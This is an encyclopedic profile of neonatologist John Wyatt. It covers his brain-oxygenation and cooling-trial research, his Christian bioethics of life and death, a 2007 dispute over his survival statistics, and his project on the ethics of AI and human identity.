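# John Wyatt: from newborn intensive care to the Christian ethics of AI

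## Who is John Wyatt, and what did he do in medicine?

John Wyatt is a British doctor, medical researcher and emeritus professor at University College London (UCL). He spent his clinical career in neonatology, the care of newborn babies, especially those who are premature or critically ill. He and colleagues at UCL worked on ways to detect and limit brain injury in babies. Wyatt is also an evangelical Christian, part of a Protestant movement that stresses the authority of the Bible and personal faith in Christ. He has written books on abortion, euthanasia and dying. Since the mid-2010s he has also written on artificial intelligence and robots, partly through a project he co-led at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge.

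John Wyatt is a specialist in newborn babies, an unusual background for someone who writes about AI. He writes about what it means to be human, not how to build AI, and he first faced that subject as a practical matter in intensive care. In the Church Times interview *John Wyatt, Emeritus Professor of Neonatal Paediatrics, Ethics and Perinatology* (2022), he said that he chose neonatology because he loved children, and realised only later that he had walked into "an ethical maelstrom". His unit could keep ever smaller babies alive, and brain scans could show damage within days of birth, but this did not settle what to do next. He now asks a related question about machines that imitate love and friendship, which is whether it matters if there is a living person on the other side.

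### Training and posts

Wyatt came to medicine from physics. He told the Church Times that he went to university intending to become a research scientist, had a spiritual crisis in his first year, and then, rather to his surprise, felt called to medicine. He trained at St Thomas's, a London teaching hospital. The best evidence for the dates is *Just listening with John Stott*, his speech in memory of the Anglican preacher who became his mentor. Wyatt recalled being a medical student in London in 1973 and in his third or fourth year in the mid-1970s, which fits a start in about 1972 or 1973.

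The year he qualified is harder to establish. The interview does not name the university where he studied physics, and neither a publisher's biography (IVP Academic's *John Wyatt*) nor a biography for a 2026 conference of Christian doctors and dentists (ICMDA's *John Wyatt*) lists his degrees.

After general training in intensive care, adult medicine and paediatrics, he moved into neonatology at University College Hospital, and by 1986 he was publishing research with the UCL group. Colleagues there still called him "Dr" in 1991. In October 2007 the chairman of a parliamentary hearing introduced him as professor of neonatal medicine at UCL, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2007). The Independent's *Doubling of baby survival rates stirs abortion debate*, which reported on a survival study he had led, also identified him as a consultant, the senior grade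 of hospital doctor in Britain.

His professorial titles vary by source. Langham Partnership, a Christian charity that Stott founded, lists two: professor of ethics and perinatology (the medicine of the period shortly before and after birth), and emeritus professor of neonatal paediatrics, ethics and perinatology. IVP Academic lists only "professor emeritus of ethics and perinatology". The most likely explanation is that he held a chair in neonatal paediatrics first, took a second title as his work turned to ethics, and later kept both in one emeritus title. None of these biographies gives a date for the change, but he was emeritus by 2021, when he gave the Stott speech.

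Sources also disagree slightly about how long he practised. Langham Partnership says he led a London intensive care unit for premature babies for 25 years, while the online magazine Seen & Unseen says he worked as a consultant neonatologist for "nearly 30 years". Both could be true, since he may have been a consultant before he led the unit.

### Measuring oxygen in the brain with light

When Wyatt joined the UCL group, Osmund Reynolds led its research. According to the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's memorial page, *Emeritus Professor Edward Osmund Royle Reynolds*, Reynolds had helped introduce new techniques for keeping newborns alive, especially those whose lungs failed. He and his colleagues then followed the survivors to see what more they could do for the developing brain. This meant finding ways to look at the brain without harming the baby, including near-infrared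 spectroscopy.

The method works because some near-infrared light passes through skin and bone, and haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in red blood cells, absorbs that light differently when it is carrying oxygen. Frans Jöbsis had described the principle in 1977, and an American group reported preliminary observations in premature babies in 1985. The UCL team added measurement in real units. In *The Development of a Near Infrared Spectroscopy System*, Cope (1991) wrote that one aim of his doctoral project was to build an instrument that could detect tiny changes in the light crossing a baby's head and convert them into concentrations.

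The conversion starts from the Beer–Lambert law, which holds for a clear liquid. Under this law, attenuation (the base-10 logarithm of light in divided by light out) equals the concentration of the absorbing substance times how strongly it absorbs times the distance the light travels. The law does not hold for a baby's head because brain tissue scatters light heavily. Photons take winding routes several times longer than the straight line from source to detector, and much of the light never reaches the detector.

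The modified Beer–Lambert law handles the first difficulty by multiplying the straight-line distance by a "differential pathlength factor" (DPF). It treats the second, the scattered loss, as an unknown constant. Nobody can measure that constant in a living baby, but if it stays the same between two readings, subtracting one reading from the other removes it:

$$\Delta A = \varepsilon \times \Delta c \times d \times \mathrm{DPF}$$

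Here ΔA is the change in attenuation, ε is the absorption strength of the substance, Δc is the change in its concentration and d is the distance between the light source and the detector.

In an example with round numbers, the source and detector sit 5 cm apart and the pathlength factor is 4, so the light travels about 20 cm. At a wavelength near 800 nanometres, haemoglobin has an absorption strength of roughly 0.8 per millimole per litre per centimetre, whether or not it carries oxygen. If the detected light drops by about 17%, attenuation has risen by 0.08, and the haemoglobin concentration has risen by 0.08 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or 0.005 millimoles per litre. This means more blood has entered the part of the brain under the detector. Ignoring the light's winding path and using 5 cm would give an answer four times too large, which is why the team put so much work into the pathlength. They estimated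 it by timing light pulses, because a pulse that takes longer to cross the tissue has travelled further. Wyatt, Cope and the physicist David Delpy published a measurement of the pathlength in newborn infants in 1990.

A reading at one wavelength gives only the total amount of haemoglobin. To distinguish haemoglobin that carries oxygen from haemoglobin that doesn't, the instrument repeats the reading at other wavelengths, some absorbed more by the first form and some by the second. This gives simultaneous equations, and solving them shows whether the blood is losing oxygen or the amount of blood has changed. Cope also tried to measure a third substance, cytochrome c oxidase, an enzyme that cells need to use oxygen, but its signal was harder to interpret.

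Wyatt was first author of the paper that brought this to the cotside. *Quantification of cerebral oxygenation and hemodynamics in sick newborn infants*, published with Cope, Delpy and others in The Lancet in 1986, measured changes in brain oxygenation and blood volume in ill babies. Papers followed in 1988 on blood flow in the brain and in 1990 on how indomethacin, a drug for premature babies, affected the brain's circulation.

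The technique tracked only changes from a starting point, so a baby who was already short of oxygen when the recording began could look stable. Cope also listed movement of the probes and changes in how the tissue scattered light among the sources of error.

Delpy supervised the project, Cope designed and built the instrument, and several other physicists and physiologists supplied the theory and the animal work. The clinicians were Reynolds, Wyatt and David Edwards. Cope wrote in his acknowledgements that without them "this work would have had no purpose".

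### The injury that comes hours later

A second line of work at UCL changed how doctors thought about babies who run short of oxygen and blood flow around birth. It suggested that some of the harm to the brain happens after the shortage, so treatment given once a doctor has revived the baby might still help.

Reynolds's group could check this with phosphorus magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which uses a strong magnet to measure the phosphorus compounds in which cells store energy. In many babies with severe oxygen loss at birth, energy levels looked close to normal soon after resuscitation, then fell over the next day or two even though the babies now had enough oxygen. Researchers call this second fall secondary energy failure. Babies with more severe secondary energy failure tended to do worse.

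The group studied the sequence under controlled conditions in newborn piglets. They cut the oxygen and blood supply to the brain until its energy stores were almost gone, restored the supply, and took recordings for two days. The energy stores recovered and then failed again. In a further experiment, led by Marianne Thoresen and published in 1995, the group cooled piglets by a few degrees for twelve hours after resuscitation, and the second failure was much milder. Wyatt was one of many co-authors on this work. In Auckland, Peter Gluckman and Alistair Gunn's group found that cooling the head protected the brains of fetal sheep.

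By 2010 this was settled enough that Edwards, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2010) gave it only a sentence of background in *Neurological outcomes at 18 months of age after moderate hypothermia*, writing that damage after oxygen loss "is delayed for several hours". This delay lets clinicians start a treatment before the second failure takes hold. The trials set the window for starting at six hours from birth.

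### CoolCap

Sick babies vary more than the piglets and sheep used in experiments, which are healthy until the experimenter intervenes. So the London and Auckland researchers, with colleagues elsewhere, ran a randomised trial in babies, which became known as CoolCap. Gluckman, Wyatt and colleagues (2005) reported it in *Selective head cooling with mild systemic hypothermia after neonatal encephalopathy*, on which Wyatt was second of eleven authors.

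The trial enrolled 234 babies born at term with moderate or severe encephalopathy, meaning disturbed brain function after birth, and an abnormal reading on a simple continuous monitor of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers randomly assigned 116 babies to cooling and 118 to usual care. The babies in the cooling group wore a cap with cold fluid running through it for 72 hours, starting within six hours of birth, while staff kept their body temperature at 34–35°C. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers counted how many had died or had a severe disability.

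The researchers could trace 218 of the babies. In the usual-care group, 73 of 110 (66%) had died or were severely disabled, against 59 of 108 (55%) in the cooled group. The odds of a bad outcome were 73 to 37 without cooling and 59 to 49 with it, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.61. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 1.09, with a p-value of 0.1. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the main result was not statistically significant.

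An 11-point difference is large, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. After adjusting for how abnormal the babies' brain activity had been at the start, the researchers got a borderline odds ratio of 0.57 (interval 0.32 to 1.01). They had also chosen two subgroups in advance. Cooling seemed to help a good deal among the 172 babies with less severe abnormalities (odds ratio 0.42, interval 0.22 to 0.80), but did not seem to help the 46 with the most severe. Based on that split, the researchers concluded that cooling did not protect the mixed population but might benefit the less severely affected babies. That was reasonable, but 46 babies are too few to show that cooling fails in the worst cases, and the interval for that group (0.49 to 6.4) allowed for either a large benefit or serious harm.

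In 2006, after CoolCap, a workshop convened by the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development concluded that the evidence was still too limited to make cooling standard care.

### What later trials found

The case became much stronger when Edwards and colleagues pooled CoolCap with two trials of whole-body cooling, one American and one mostly British, for a total of 767 babies. Only the American trial had reached significance alone. In the pooled data, the risk ratio for death or disability was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.93. For every nine babies cooled, one more escaped death or severe disability, with a plausible range from one in 5 to one in 25. Cooled babies were also about one and a half times as likely to survive with normal brain function, which answered the worry that cooling might merely turn deaths into severe disabilities. Across ten trials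 that reported deaths, 26% of cooled babies died, compared with 33% of those not cooled.

Five of the ten people who wrote this analysis had also co-written the CoolCap paper, though Wyatt was not one of the ten. Staff in the three main trials knew which babies were being cooled, since this was hard to hide. But the people who assessed the children at 18 months did not know which had been cooled, and they saw at least 93% of the children in each trial. The three trials' results also agreed closely. The pooled data gave only weak support to CoolCap's split by severity. The benefit looked larger in moderate cases than in severe ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

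Wyatt has said his greatest surprise was that the treatment worked, and that it is now standard in hospitals around the world. This is fair for rich countries but has turned out to be wrong in an important way for poorer ones.

*Hypothermia for moderate or severe neonatal encephalopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Thayyil, Pant and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest cooling trial in newborns up to that time, with 408 babies in seven intensive care units in India, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Experienced staff with proper equipment cooled half of the babies to 33.5°C for 72 hours. The trial found no sign of benefit, since 50% of the cooled babies died or had a moderate or severe disability, compared with 47% of the others. More of the cooled babies died (42%, compared with 31%), and this difference was statistically significant. A small Ugandan pilot had hinted at this earlier,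 with deaths among 7 of 21 cooled babies and 1 of 15 others. But small trials of weaker quality had suggested that cooling helped, and many poorer countries had already included it in their guidelines. Thayyil and colleagues concluded that doctors in such countries should not offer cooling, even in well-equipped units.

They explain the result by the timing of the injury. Most of the South Asian babies had seizures within a few hours of birth, and their scans suggested repeated, intermittent shortages of oxygen. This points to damage that began well before delivery. In piglets, the UCL group had found an interval between the first injury and the second failure after a single sharp loss of oxygen. If the babies' injuries did begin earlier, that interval may have ended before cooling could start. The trial did not test this directly, and it leaves open why cooling raised the number of deaths.

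## What did he argue about the beginning and end of life?

While Wyatt was learning to keep very small babies alive, he belonged to All Souls, Langham Place, an evangelical Anglican church in central London that encouraged its members to think about their work as Christians. He had joined as a medical student. According to Langham Partnership, his mentor John Stott invited him to be one of the first members of a group that discussed books and culture, and Wyatt later became one of Stott's main medical advisers. Wyatt helped to update Stott's *Issues Facing Christians Today* and persuaded Stott to include two very personal chapters, on dependence and death, in Stott's last book, *The Radical Disciple*.

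Stott called his method "double listening". In *Authentic relationships in an artificial world*, a lecture in a series named after Stott, Wyatt (2024) described it as paying close attention to the contemporary world as well as to the Bible and the church, and reading each in the light of the other. Wyatt calls biblical truth "unchanging", so Christians can bring new questions from the modern world to the Bible but can't use the modern world to overrule it.

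In a passage quoted in Equip's *Matters of Life and Death* (2012), a summary for Christian readers, Wyatt advises people to immerse themselves in the whole Bible and work out from there how it applies to the modern world. This approach is often needed in medicine, because no biblical writer knew about ventilators or the persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but no sign of awareness. It leaves plenty of room for judgement, and Wyatt accepts that sincere Christians have reached different conclusions about abortion and euthanasia.

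### Matters of Life and Death

Wyatt's main book on these questions is *Matters of Life and Death*. It grew out of his London Lectures in Contemporary Christianity, which he dates to 1996, although Meynell (2009), in *John Wyatt's Matters of Life and Death (2nd edition now out)*, gives 1997. The first edition came out in 1998. In a notice also titled *Matters of Life and Death*, the Christian Medical Fellowship, an association of British Christian doctors, describes the 2009 edition as extensively revised, with new topics in bioethics and some changes in Wyatt's own thinking. The chapters run from fertility treatment and fetal screening to euthanasia. Wyatt told the Church Times that the book had been used as a bioethics textbook at Moscow State University.

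In *Matters of Life and Death*, Wyatt starts with reductionism, which means explaining something through its smallest parts. He accepts this as a scientific method, but uses the example of a sentence on a computer screen to show its limits. The physics of light may explain why the words look distorted at the edge, but not why the sentence is in English rather than Chinese. He thinks the mistake is to go from using the method to believing that people are nothing but chemicals. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay called this "nothing buttery", and Wyatt's main example is the zoologist Richard Dawkins, who described human beings as survival machines for their genes.

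Wyatt has two objections to this picture. First, people design machines for a purpose, so someone who thinks nobody designed the human body for a purpose should not call it a machine. Second, if evolution shaped our brains only for survival, we have no reason to trust the beliefs they produce, including any belief in reductionism. The first objection works against a loose metaphor, but not against the claim that physical processes explain everything the body does. The second is weaker than it looks, because an animal that misjudges where a cliff edge is will probably not live long. Evolution therefore gives some reason to trust everyday beliefs, though perhaps less reason to trust beliefs about philosophy.

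Wyatt relies on the Bible to show that human beings have special worth, which neither objection would establish. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. An image gets its meaning from what it depicts, so on this view human worth comes from God and does not depend on what a person can do. People's abilities differ and change over a lifetime, but their relation to God stays the same. A premature baby, a disabled adult and a dying patient therefore all have full worth, so deliberately killing any of them is an offence against God, and strong people have a duty to protect weak ones. In *Neonatal ethics*, a leaflet for the Christian Medical Fellowship, Wyatt adds an argument from the New Testament. Christians believe that God came to earth as a helpless baby, so they can hardly think less of babies for being helpless.

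### When to stop treatment

The leaflet opens with a 500-gram baby born at 23 weeks of gestation, 17 weeks early. Wyatt puts the chance of survival with full intensive care at about 50% and says many such babies will have long-term developmental problems. Doctors must decide whether to start intensive care or let the baby die peacefully.

His principles suggest how doctors might proceed, though he gives no ruling on this baby. The purpose of intensive care is to support someone while they recover, so a real chance of recovery is a reason to try it. Doctors can then use brain scans in the first hours and days to predict, with moderate accuracy, how the child will develop. If treatment is only prolonging the baby's death, or its burdens outweigh its benefits, the doctors should discuss this with the parents and stop if the parents agree. Wyatt says hopeless treatment can even become "a technological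 form of child abuse". If doctors and parents disagree, he suggests a second opinion, and going to court only if they reach complete deadlock.

Wyatt argues that stopping intensive care does not end the duty to care for the baby. Staff should still relieve pain, breathlessness and convulsions, and the parents should be able to hold their child. He also counts giving milk and fluids through a tube as basic care, except in extreme cases where the gut does not work. This is more contested than he makes it sound. In 1993 the Law Lords treated tube feeding as medical treatment that doctors could lawfully withdraw from Tony Bland, a young man in a persistent vegetative state.

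Wyatt rules out deliberate killing, for example by lethal injection. He says doctors may decide that a treatment is not worthwhile but must never decide that a life is not worthwhile. This distinction is clear when the baby will die soon whatever anyone does, but much less clear when treatment would keep a baby alive with a severe brain injury. Wyatt says that intensive care may then bring little or no benefit, because in the worst cases the child could never live independently or form relationships. But this is a judgement about the life that the treatment would make possible, so the decision about whether to let the child die depends on the child's abilities. Wyatt can still say that the child's worth is undiminished and forbid killing on that ground.

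### The dispute with Singer and Harris

The philosophers Peter Singer and John Harris say that a being's abilities should also determine its worth. For Singer, a person is a being that is aware of its own existence over time. Harris, in *The Value of Life* (1985), similarly asks whether a being can value its own existence. Both reason that death does a special harm to someone who wants to go on living, which a newborn can't yet want. On this view, killing a newborn may be terribly wrong for other reasons, such as what it does to the parents, but it is not the same wrong as killing an adult. Singer also argues that belonging to the human species can't give a being this worth by itself, since favouring one's own species is too much like favouring one's own race. He concludes that parents and doctors may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

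Wyatt's reply in *Neonatal ethics* is mostly historical. Plato and Aristotle wanted to get rid of disabled infants, Seneca defended drowning them, and the physician Soranus wrote a guide to recognising which newborns were worth rearing. Jews opposed infanticide, and the early Christians rescued abandoned babies. Wyatt thinks Singer is returning to the Greek and Roman view that a baby matters mainly for what it may become. The comparison is not quite fair, because those writers valued children for their future use to the state, while Singer gives weight to the infant's own pain and pleasure. Even if the belief that infants have equal worth has religious roots, this does not make it true.

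Singer and Wyatt both notice that society treats a fetus and a newborn of about the same age very differently, and neither thinks birth can justify the difference. Singer argues that people who accept abortion for fetal abnormality have already accepted that some disabled lives are less worthwhile, so they should be open to ending the lives of some newborns. Wyatt was troubled that his hospital saved babies at 23 and 24 weeks while doctors there aborted more mature ones, and he wants more protection before birth.

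If worth depends on self-awareness, then people with advanced dementia may lose some of their worth, and some animals may have more worth than a newborn baby. Singer accepts these kinds of consequences, but most people don't. Wyatt avoids them by relying on God, so anyone who doesn't believe in God needs another reason for giving special worth to every human being and no other animal.

The practical ban on killing newborns does not depend on his theology. In *Critical care decisions in fetal and neonatal medicine* (2006), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a secular body, also rejected such killing, even for babies in an intolerable condition with no prospect of improvement. It appealed to doctors' professional duty to preserve life where they can and to the risk that parents would stop trusting them.

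### The 2007 evidence on survival

The survival of babies born at 23 weeks also mattered in the political debate over abortion. In 1990 Parliament had lowered the limit for most abortions from 28 weeks to 24, after doctors became better at saving premature babies. In 2007 the Commons Science and Technology Committee examined whether the science had changed again, leaving ethics out of its inquiry. Wyatt told the committee in writing that at University College London Hospital (UCLH), between 1996 and 2000, 42% of babies born at 23 weeks and 72% of those born at 24 weeks survived.

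The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Twelfth Report* lists several problems with this evidence. Wyatt had cited a 2004 conference abstract that did not contain the figures, and nobody had published the 23-week figure in a peer-reviewed journal. He had also told the committee that the percentages covered all babies born alive, but they covered only babies admitted to intensive care. They therefore left out any who died in the delivery room and included babies transferred from other hospitals.

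In his *Supplementary memorandum* (2007), Wyatt said that the original figures came from a conference presentation. He reanalysed the data, this time counting every baby born alive at UCLH and excluding those transferred in. The table compares his new figures with EPICure, a study of every baby born before 26 weeks in the UK and Ireland between March and December 1995.

| Weeks of gestation | UCLH, 1996–2000: alive at one year, out of those born alive | EPICure, 1995: survived to leave hospital, out of those born alive |
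|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 138 (1%) |
| 23 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 26 of 241 (11%) |
| 24 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 100 of 382 (26%) |
| 25 | 20 of 26 (77%) | 186 of 424 (44%) |

The committee pointed out that survival at UCLH seemed better at 22 weeks than at 23, and better at 24 than at 25, which can only be an accident of small numbers. Wyatt had told the hearing that small numbers bring large statistical errors. At 23 weeks, 6 of 13 babies survived, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 75%. But the national figure of 11% is well below that range, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. UCLH may have given better care, tried harder to save babies whom other hospitals would have let die, or had healthier babies to begin with. The committee also heard about UCLH because its results were good, so it is a poor guide to what other specialist units could do.

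Oddly, the survival rates rose when Wyatt added the delivery-room deaths. He explained that there were only five such deaths among 69 babies, and that babies born in a major centre tend to do better than those transferred there after birth. But the committee cited research from the Trent region of England in which transferred babies had done better than expected, probably because only the stronger ones made the journey.

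The larger disagreement was over which evidence should count. At the hearing Wyatt compared the question with breast cancer, where someone might want to know both the national survival rate and the rate at a specialist centre. The committee replied that a national law needs national data, and that EPICure had found no difference in survival between units that treated many of these babies and units that treated few. The committee concluded that there was no good evidence of improved survival below 24 weeks since 1990. According to the committee's *Minutes of Evidence*, Neil Marlow, one of EPICure's leaders, saw "no incompatibility" between his own evidence and Wyatt's, because medicine needs some centres that try to extend what is possible. He also estimated that about a quarter of babies born at 23 to 25 weeks would have serious lifelong disabilities. Wyatt agreed that the risks were high,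 but resisted any suggestion that such lives had no value.

The argument soon became personal. The committee asked witnesses to declare relevant memberships, and newspapers reported that some belonged to the Christian Medical Fellowship. Wyatt was a member and had chaired its study group. Saunders and Fergusson (2007), replying for the Fellowship, said that its members had not mentioned belonging to it because nobody had asked and the inquiry excluded ethics. On 27 October the doctor and columnist Ben Goldacre criticised Wyatt's figures in a *Guardian* piece called "Some numbers in the abortion debate just can't be relied on". Two MPs on the committee, Nadine Dorries and Bob Spink, wrote an alternative draft, which was printed with the *Twelfth Report* (2007). They complained in it that an article in that day's *Guardian* was a personal attack and drew on a leak from the committee. But they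 also asked their colleagues to remove all unpublished findings from the report, including the UCLH survival rates. Wyatt's membership was a good reason to check his numbers carefully, but the faults that the committee found would have been faults whoever had given the evidence.

Wyatt and his colleagues published their data in a peer-reviewed journal in early 2008. Survival among babies born at 22 to 25 weeks had risen from 32% in the early 1980s to 71% in the late 1990s. Publication answered the complaint about peer review but did little to settle the argument about the limit, as Ministry of Truth, a blog hostile to anti-abortion campaigners, argued at the time. The figures again covered only babies admitted to intensive care and combined births before and after 24 weeks. In Wyatt's reanalysis, 48 of the 69 babies were born at 24 or 25 weeks.

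A larger study from the Trent region followed in May. No baby born there at 22 weeks had survived, and fewer than 10% of those born at 23 weeks had. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The viability of fetuses and the abortion debate* (2008) offered a sensible way to read the two studies together. Viability means that a baby can survive if every effort is made, and the London data showed that some can even at 22 weeks, but not what proportion of all fetuses would.

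Survival rates do not obviously matter to Wyatt's own ethics. If worth does not depend on abilities, it can't depend on the ability to survive outside the womb, so better survival rates don't give a fetus more worth. The figures can persuade only people who already think that the abortion limit should follow viability. Wyatt has continued to argue with them on those terms. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, lists him among the medical professionals who signed a later letter in favour of a 22-week limit. Fetal medicine doctors wrote to MPs to oppose that limit, and the British Maternal and Fetal Medicine Society published their warning that women who seek abortions at 22 to 24 weeks are often very vulnerable. Wyatt told the Church Times in 2022 that the law is "a very blunt instrument" in this area, and that he would rather support women through pregnancy centres. According to ICMDA, he is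 now President of the Christian Medical Fellowship.

### Assisted suicide and dying well

Wyatt has written two shorter books about the end of life. *Right to Die?* addresses the public debate about euthanasia, in which a doctor gives a patient a lethal drug, and assisted suicide, in which the patient takes it. *Dying Well* is about how Christians can face death and care for people who are dying. In *Christian end-of-life care*, his review of *Dying Well*, Meirion-Jones (2018) began with a line from the 1662 Book of Common Prayer that asks God to deliver people from sudden death. Christians traditionally feared a sudden death because it left no time to prepare, whereas many people now hope for one.

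When both books came out, helping someone to commit suicide was a crime in England and Wales under the Suicide Act 1961. By the time of Wyatt's 2024 lecture, the House of Commons was debating a bill to legalise it for some patients.

Wyatt's basic objection to assisted dying is the one he makes about newborns, that nobody may deliberately end a life made in God's image. The main argument against him is from autonomy. A dying adult who is thinking clearly can already refuse a ventilator, knowing that this will mean death, and Wyatt accepts that doctors may withdraw one. On this argument, the same adult should also be allowed to ask for a lethal drug. People who do not believe in God have no reason to accept a limit that rests on the image of God, and those who do believe can decline the drug. Wyatt's work with babies helps him less here than it might seem, because a dying adult can say what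 they want, while doctors and parents have to decide what is in a baby's interests.

Wyatt distrusts the idea that people are isolated individuals who make their choices alone. Stott's chapter on dependence makes the related point that needing other people is as normal in old age as in infancy. This is a good answer to someone who wants to die only because they fear being a burden, but a weaker one to someone who has plenty of support and still wants to die.

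In *Euthanasia is too cruel to doctors*, an article for The Spectator, Wyatt made an argument that needs no religious premise. He wrote that public debate tends to focus on the patient, but that doctors would be central to the process and would bear some of the harm. If he is right, the choice does not affect only the patient. Supporters of a change in the law can reply that doctors who object could refuse to take part. The argument is also stronger against euthanasia, where the doctor gives the fatal dose, than against assisted suicide, where the doctor prescribes it and the patient decides whether to take it.

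## How did he come to work on AI and robots?

Wyatt took up AI in the mid-2010s through the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, a research and teaching centre in Cambridge. He gave most of his early talks on AI at the Institute.

His professorial title remained with UCL, and he did not take up a chair in Cambridge. *Robots, Humans and the Ethics of AI* (2017), a recording of a public event by the Christian think tank Theos, describes him as co-principal investigator, meaning that he shared the lead of one research project. The Faraday Institute later called him an associate, and he calls himself a senior researcher there. According to the Institute's *Prof John Wyatt*, he supervised junior researchers, taught and spoke in public. These sources do not show whether the Institute employed him. He seems to have co-led one project and then kept a looser, long-term connection.

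### The reasons he gives

On the Faraday Institute page, Wyatt again traces his interest in the ethics of technology to his work with newborn babies. About AI and robotics, he says only that he is "also fascinated" by the issues they raise.

In his 2024 lecture, Wyatt gave a religious reason for working on AI. He recalled that when he lectured on medical ethics in 1996, AI was "in the doldrums" and most experts had given up hope that computers would ever match human thinking. The world had changed since then, he said, and Stott's double listening required Christians to pay attention. In *What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, a 2023 interview with an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, he said Christians were rightly putting great effort into sexuality and abortion, but their thinking on AI was "way behind the curve". He gave both explanations years after he had started this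 work, so hindsight may have shaped them.

His earlier objection to describing people as machines, which he made in *Matters of Life and Death*, is also a likely link to his work on AI and robots, though he does not give it as a reason. In a talk on biomedical technology, covered in Christian Today's *Christians called to preserve human identity amid scientific advancements*, he blamed growing support for euthanasia on "machine thinking" and the importance people attach to autonomy. He argued that people had come to see a sick body as a machine that had failed. Someone with this worry would naturally take an interest in machines that behave like people.

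### Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines

The money came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which gave the Faraday Institute about $5.8 million for a programme called The Science of Human Flourishing. The grant ran from April 2015 to September 2018, according to the foundation's *The Science of Human Flourishing*, although the AI project's web page described the programme as lasting three years. The grant paid for a good deal of public outreach and six research projects, including ones on physics, mystical experience and how people form character in hard times. The foundation's record does not show how much went to AI.

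Wyatt led the AI project, "Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines", with Peter Robinson, a professor at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who had written her doctoral thesis on a New Age movement, worked on it as a research associate. Wyatt remembered the project ending just before the pandemic in 2020, well after the grant ran out. The group may have kept working on its book.

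Their hypothesis was that people's growing contact with intelligent machines was changing what both scholars and the general public think a human being is. The proposal, Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Human identity in an age of machines*, breaks this into five research questions, which in plainer words are:

- How do advances in AI and robotics affect popular ideas of human nature, as films and novels express them?
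- What do they mean for Christian and other religious beliefs that human beings are unique, including the belief that God made them in his image?
- When a machine imitates human speech and behaviour well, does this teach us something new about ourselves, or does it mainly strengthen the view that we are only matter?
- If machines can imitate compassion, what happens to human relationships, and to the care of children and of disabled and elderly people?
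- What rules should govern machines that interact with people, and should governments control the making of human-like robots?

The team planned to answer these questions through small discussion groups and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on answers. They would invite specialists in computing, philosophy, theology, neuroscience and the social sciences, as well as people from politics and regulation.

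This is a sensible way to find out what specialists think, but it doesn't test the hypothesis well. To show that machines are changing the public's idea of a human being, researchers would need to ask ordinary people at two or more points in time and check whether those who dealt with machines most had changed their minds most. The method is much better suited to the proposal's other, more modest aim of getting people from different disciplines to talk to each other.

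The published summaries contain no such test. The Faraday Institute's *The Science of Human Flourishing* (2020), which sums up all six projects in about a page, gives no findings from the interviews and no measure of any change in belief. It concludes that AI can mimic many human responses but "lacks creativity and personhood". The claim about creativity has not held up well. By 2023 Wyatt was describing systems that could produce text, images, music and video, and he compared them to science fiction. The claim about personhood is philosophical, and interviews could not have settled it.

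The project also expected the wrong kind of machine. In *Human identity in an age of machines*, Wyatt, Singler and Robinson were especially concerned about humanoid robots that were "becoming virtually indistinguishable from human beings" in how they looked and moved. No robot of the mid-2010s came close, and the machines that later imitated people convincingly were chatbots, which have no bodies. But the same description was well ahead of its time in mentioning AI that simulates empathy and emotional intelligence.

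Much of what the public saw of the project came from Singler, who made four short documentaries about AI. The Wellcome Trust and the university paid for the first, on whether robots could or should feel pain. The Faraday Institute helped to fund the other three, beginning with *Friend in the Machine* (Singler, 2017), which is about whether a robot can be a true friend. The later two deal with ethical AI and machine consciousness. In an interview for the University of Cambridge, Singler contrasted anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in machines, with its opposite, which she called "robomorphism", or treating human beings as if they were machines.

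### The talks, 2016 to 2019

Wyatt built his talks around much the same two ideas. He gave the talk *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Human Identity* (Wyatt, 2016) to a short course at the Faraday Institute in September 2016, and the recording went online that October. He and Singler appeared together at Theos in May 2017. He spoke at a science and faith workshop in January 2018 and at the Faraday Institute's summer courses in 2018 and 2019. In December 2019 he made his case in a paper on simulated relationships.

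The Faraday Institute's summary of his 2018 summer lecture, *Could a robot ever have real human identity?*, is the best record of what he was saying in these years. He began with how people describe themselves in terms used for machines, such as being "hard-wired" to like music. Wyatt thinks this can be useful, and that thinking of the brain as a computer sometimes helps scientists. But he regards these phrases as metaphors and says they do not show that people are machines.

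He then turned to machines that people treat as human. The makers of Jibo, a small household robot, advertised that "he loves to be around people". Companies have a commercial reason to talk like this, because customers who feel attached to a product may use it more and pay for upgrades. Wyatt worried that our instinctive compassion for anything human-like leaves us open to manipulation. He also asked what happens to a child who gets away with being rude to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Laws against cruelty to animals exist partly because cruelty seems to damage the people who commit it, and he wondered whether robots might need protection for the same reason, even if they feel nothing.

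Wyatt answered no to the question in his title. He used the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between treating something as an "it", to be used, and meeting someone as a "you". For Buber a machine is always an "it", but Wyatt pointed out that machines will seem more and more like a "you". If people already treat one another as things to be used, they may not notice what is wrong with a machine that treats them the same way.

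His main argument came from the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of Christian belief in which God the Son is "begotten, not made". Parents beget children, who share their nature but have their own personalities, whereas people make machines, which are products of human will and so are ours to shape and control. Wyatt concluded that a machine cannot share our nature or have a genuine relationship with us.

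The part about control applies better to a toaster than to modern AI. Developers train an AI system on huge amounts of data, and it often behaves in ways that they did not intend and cannot fully explain. This does not make it a person, but it does mean that being made no longer implies being under the maker's control. Wyatt also asked how anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious, since we only assume that other people are conscious because we are. That question alone does not settle whether a machine could be a person. Wyatt rules it out because he believes that personhood is basic to reality, cannot be reduced to matter and energy, and involves sharing in the life of God. He gives listeners who do not share that belief good reasons to be wary of robot companies, but little reason to think that a robot could never be a person.

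### The Robot Will See You Now

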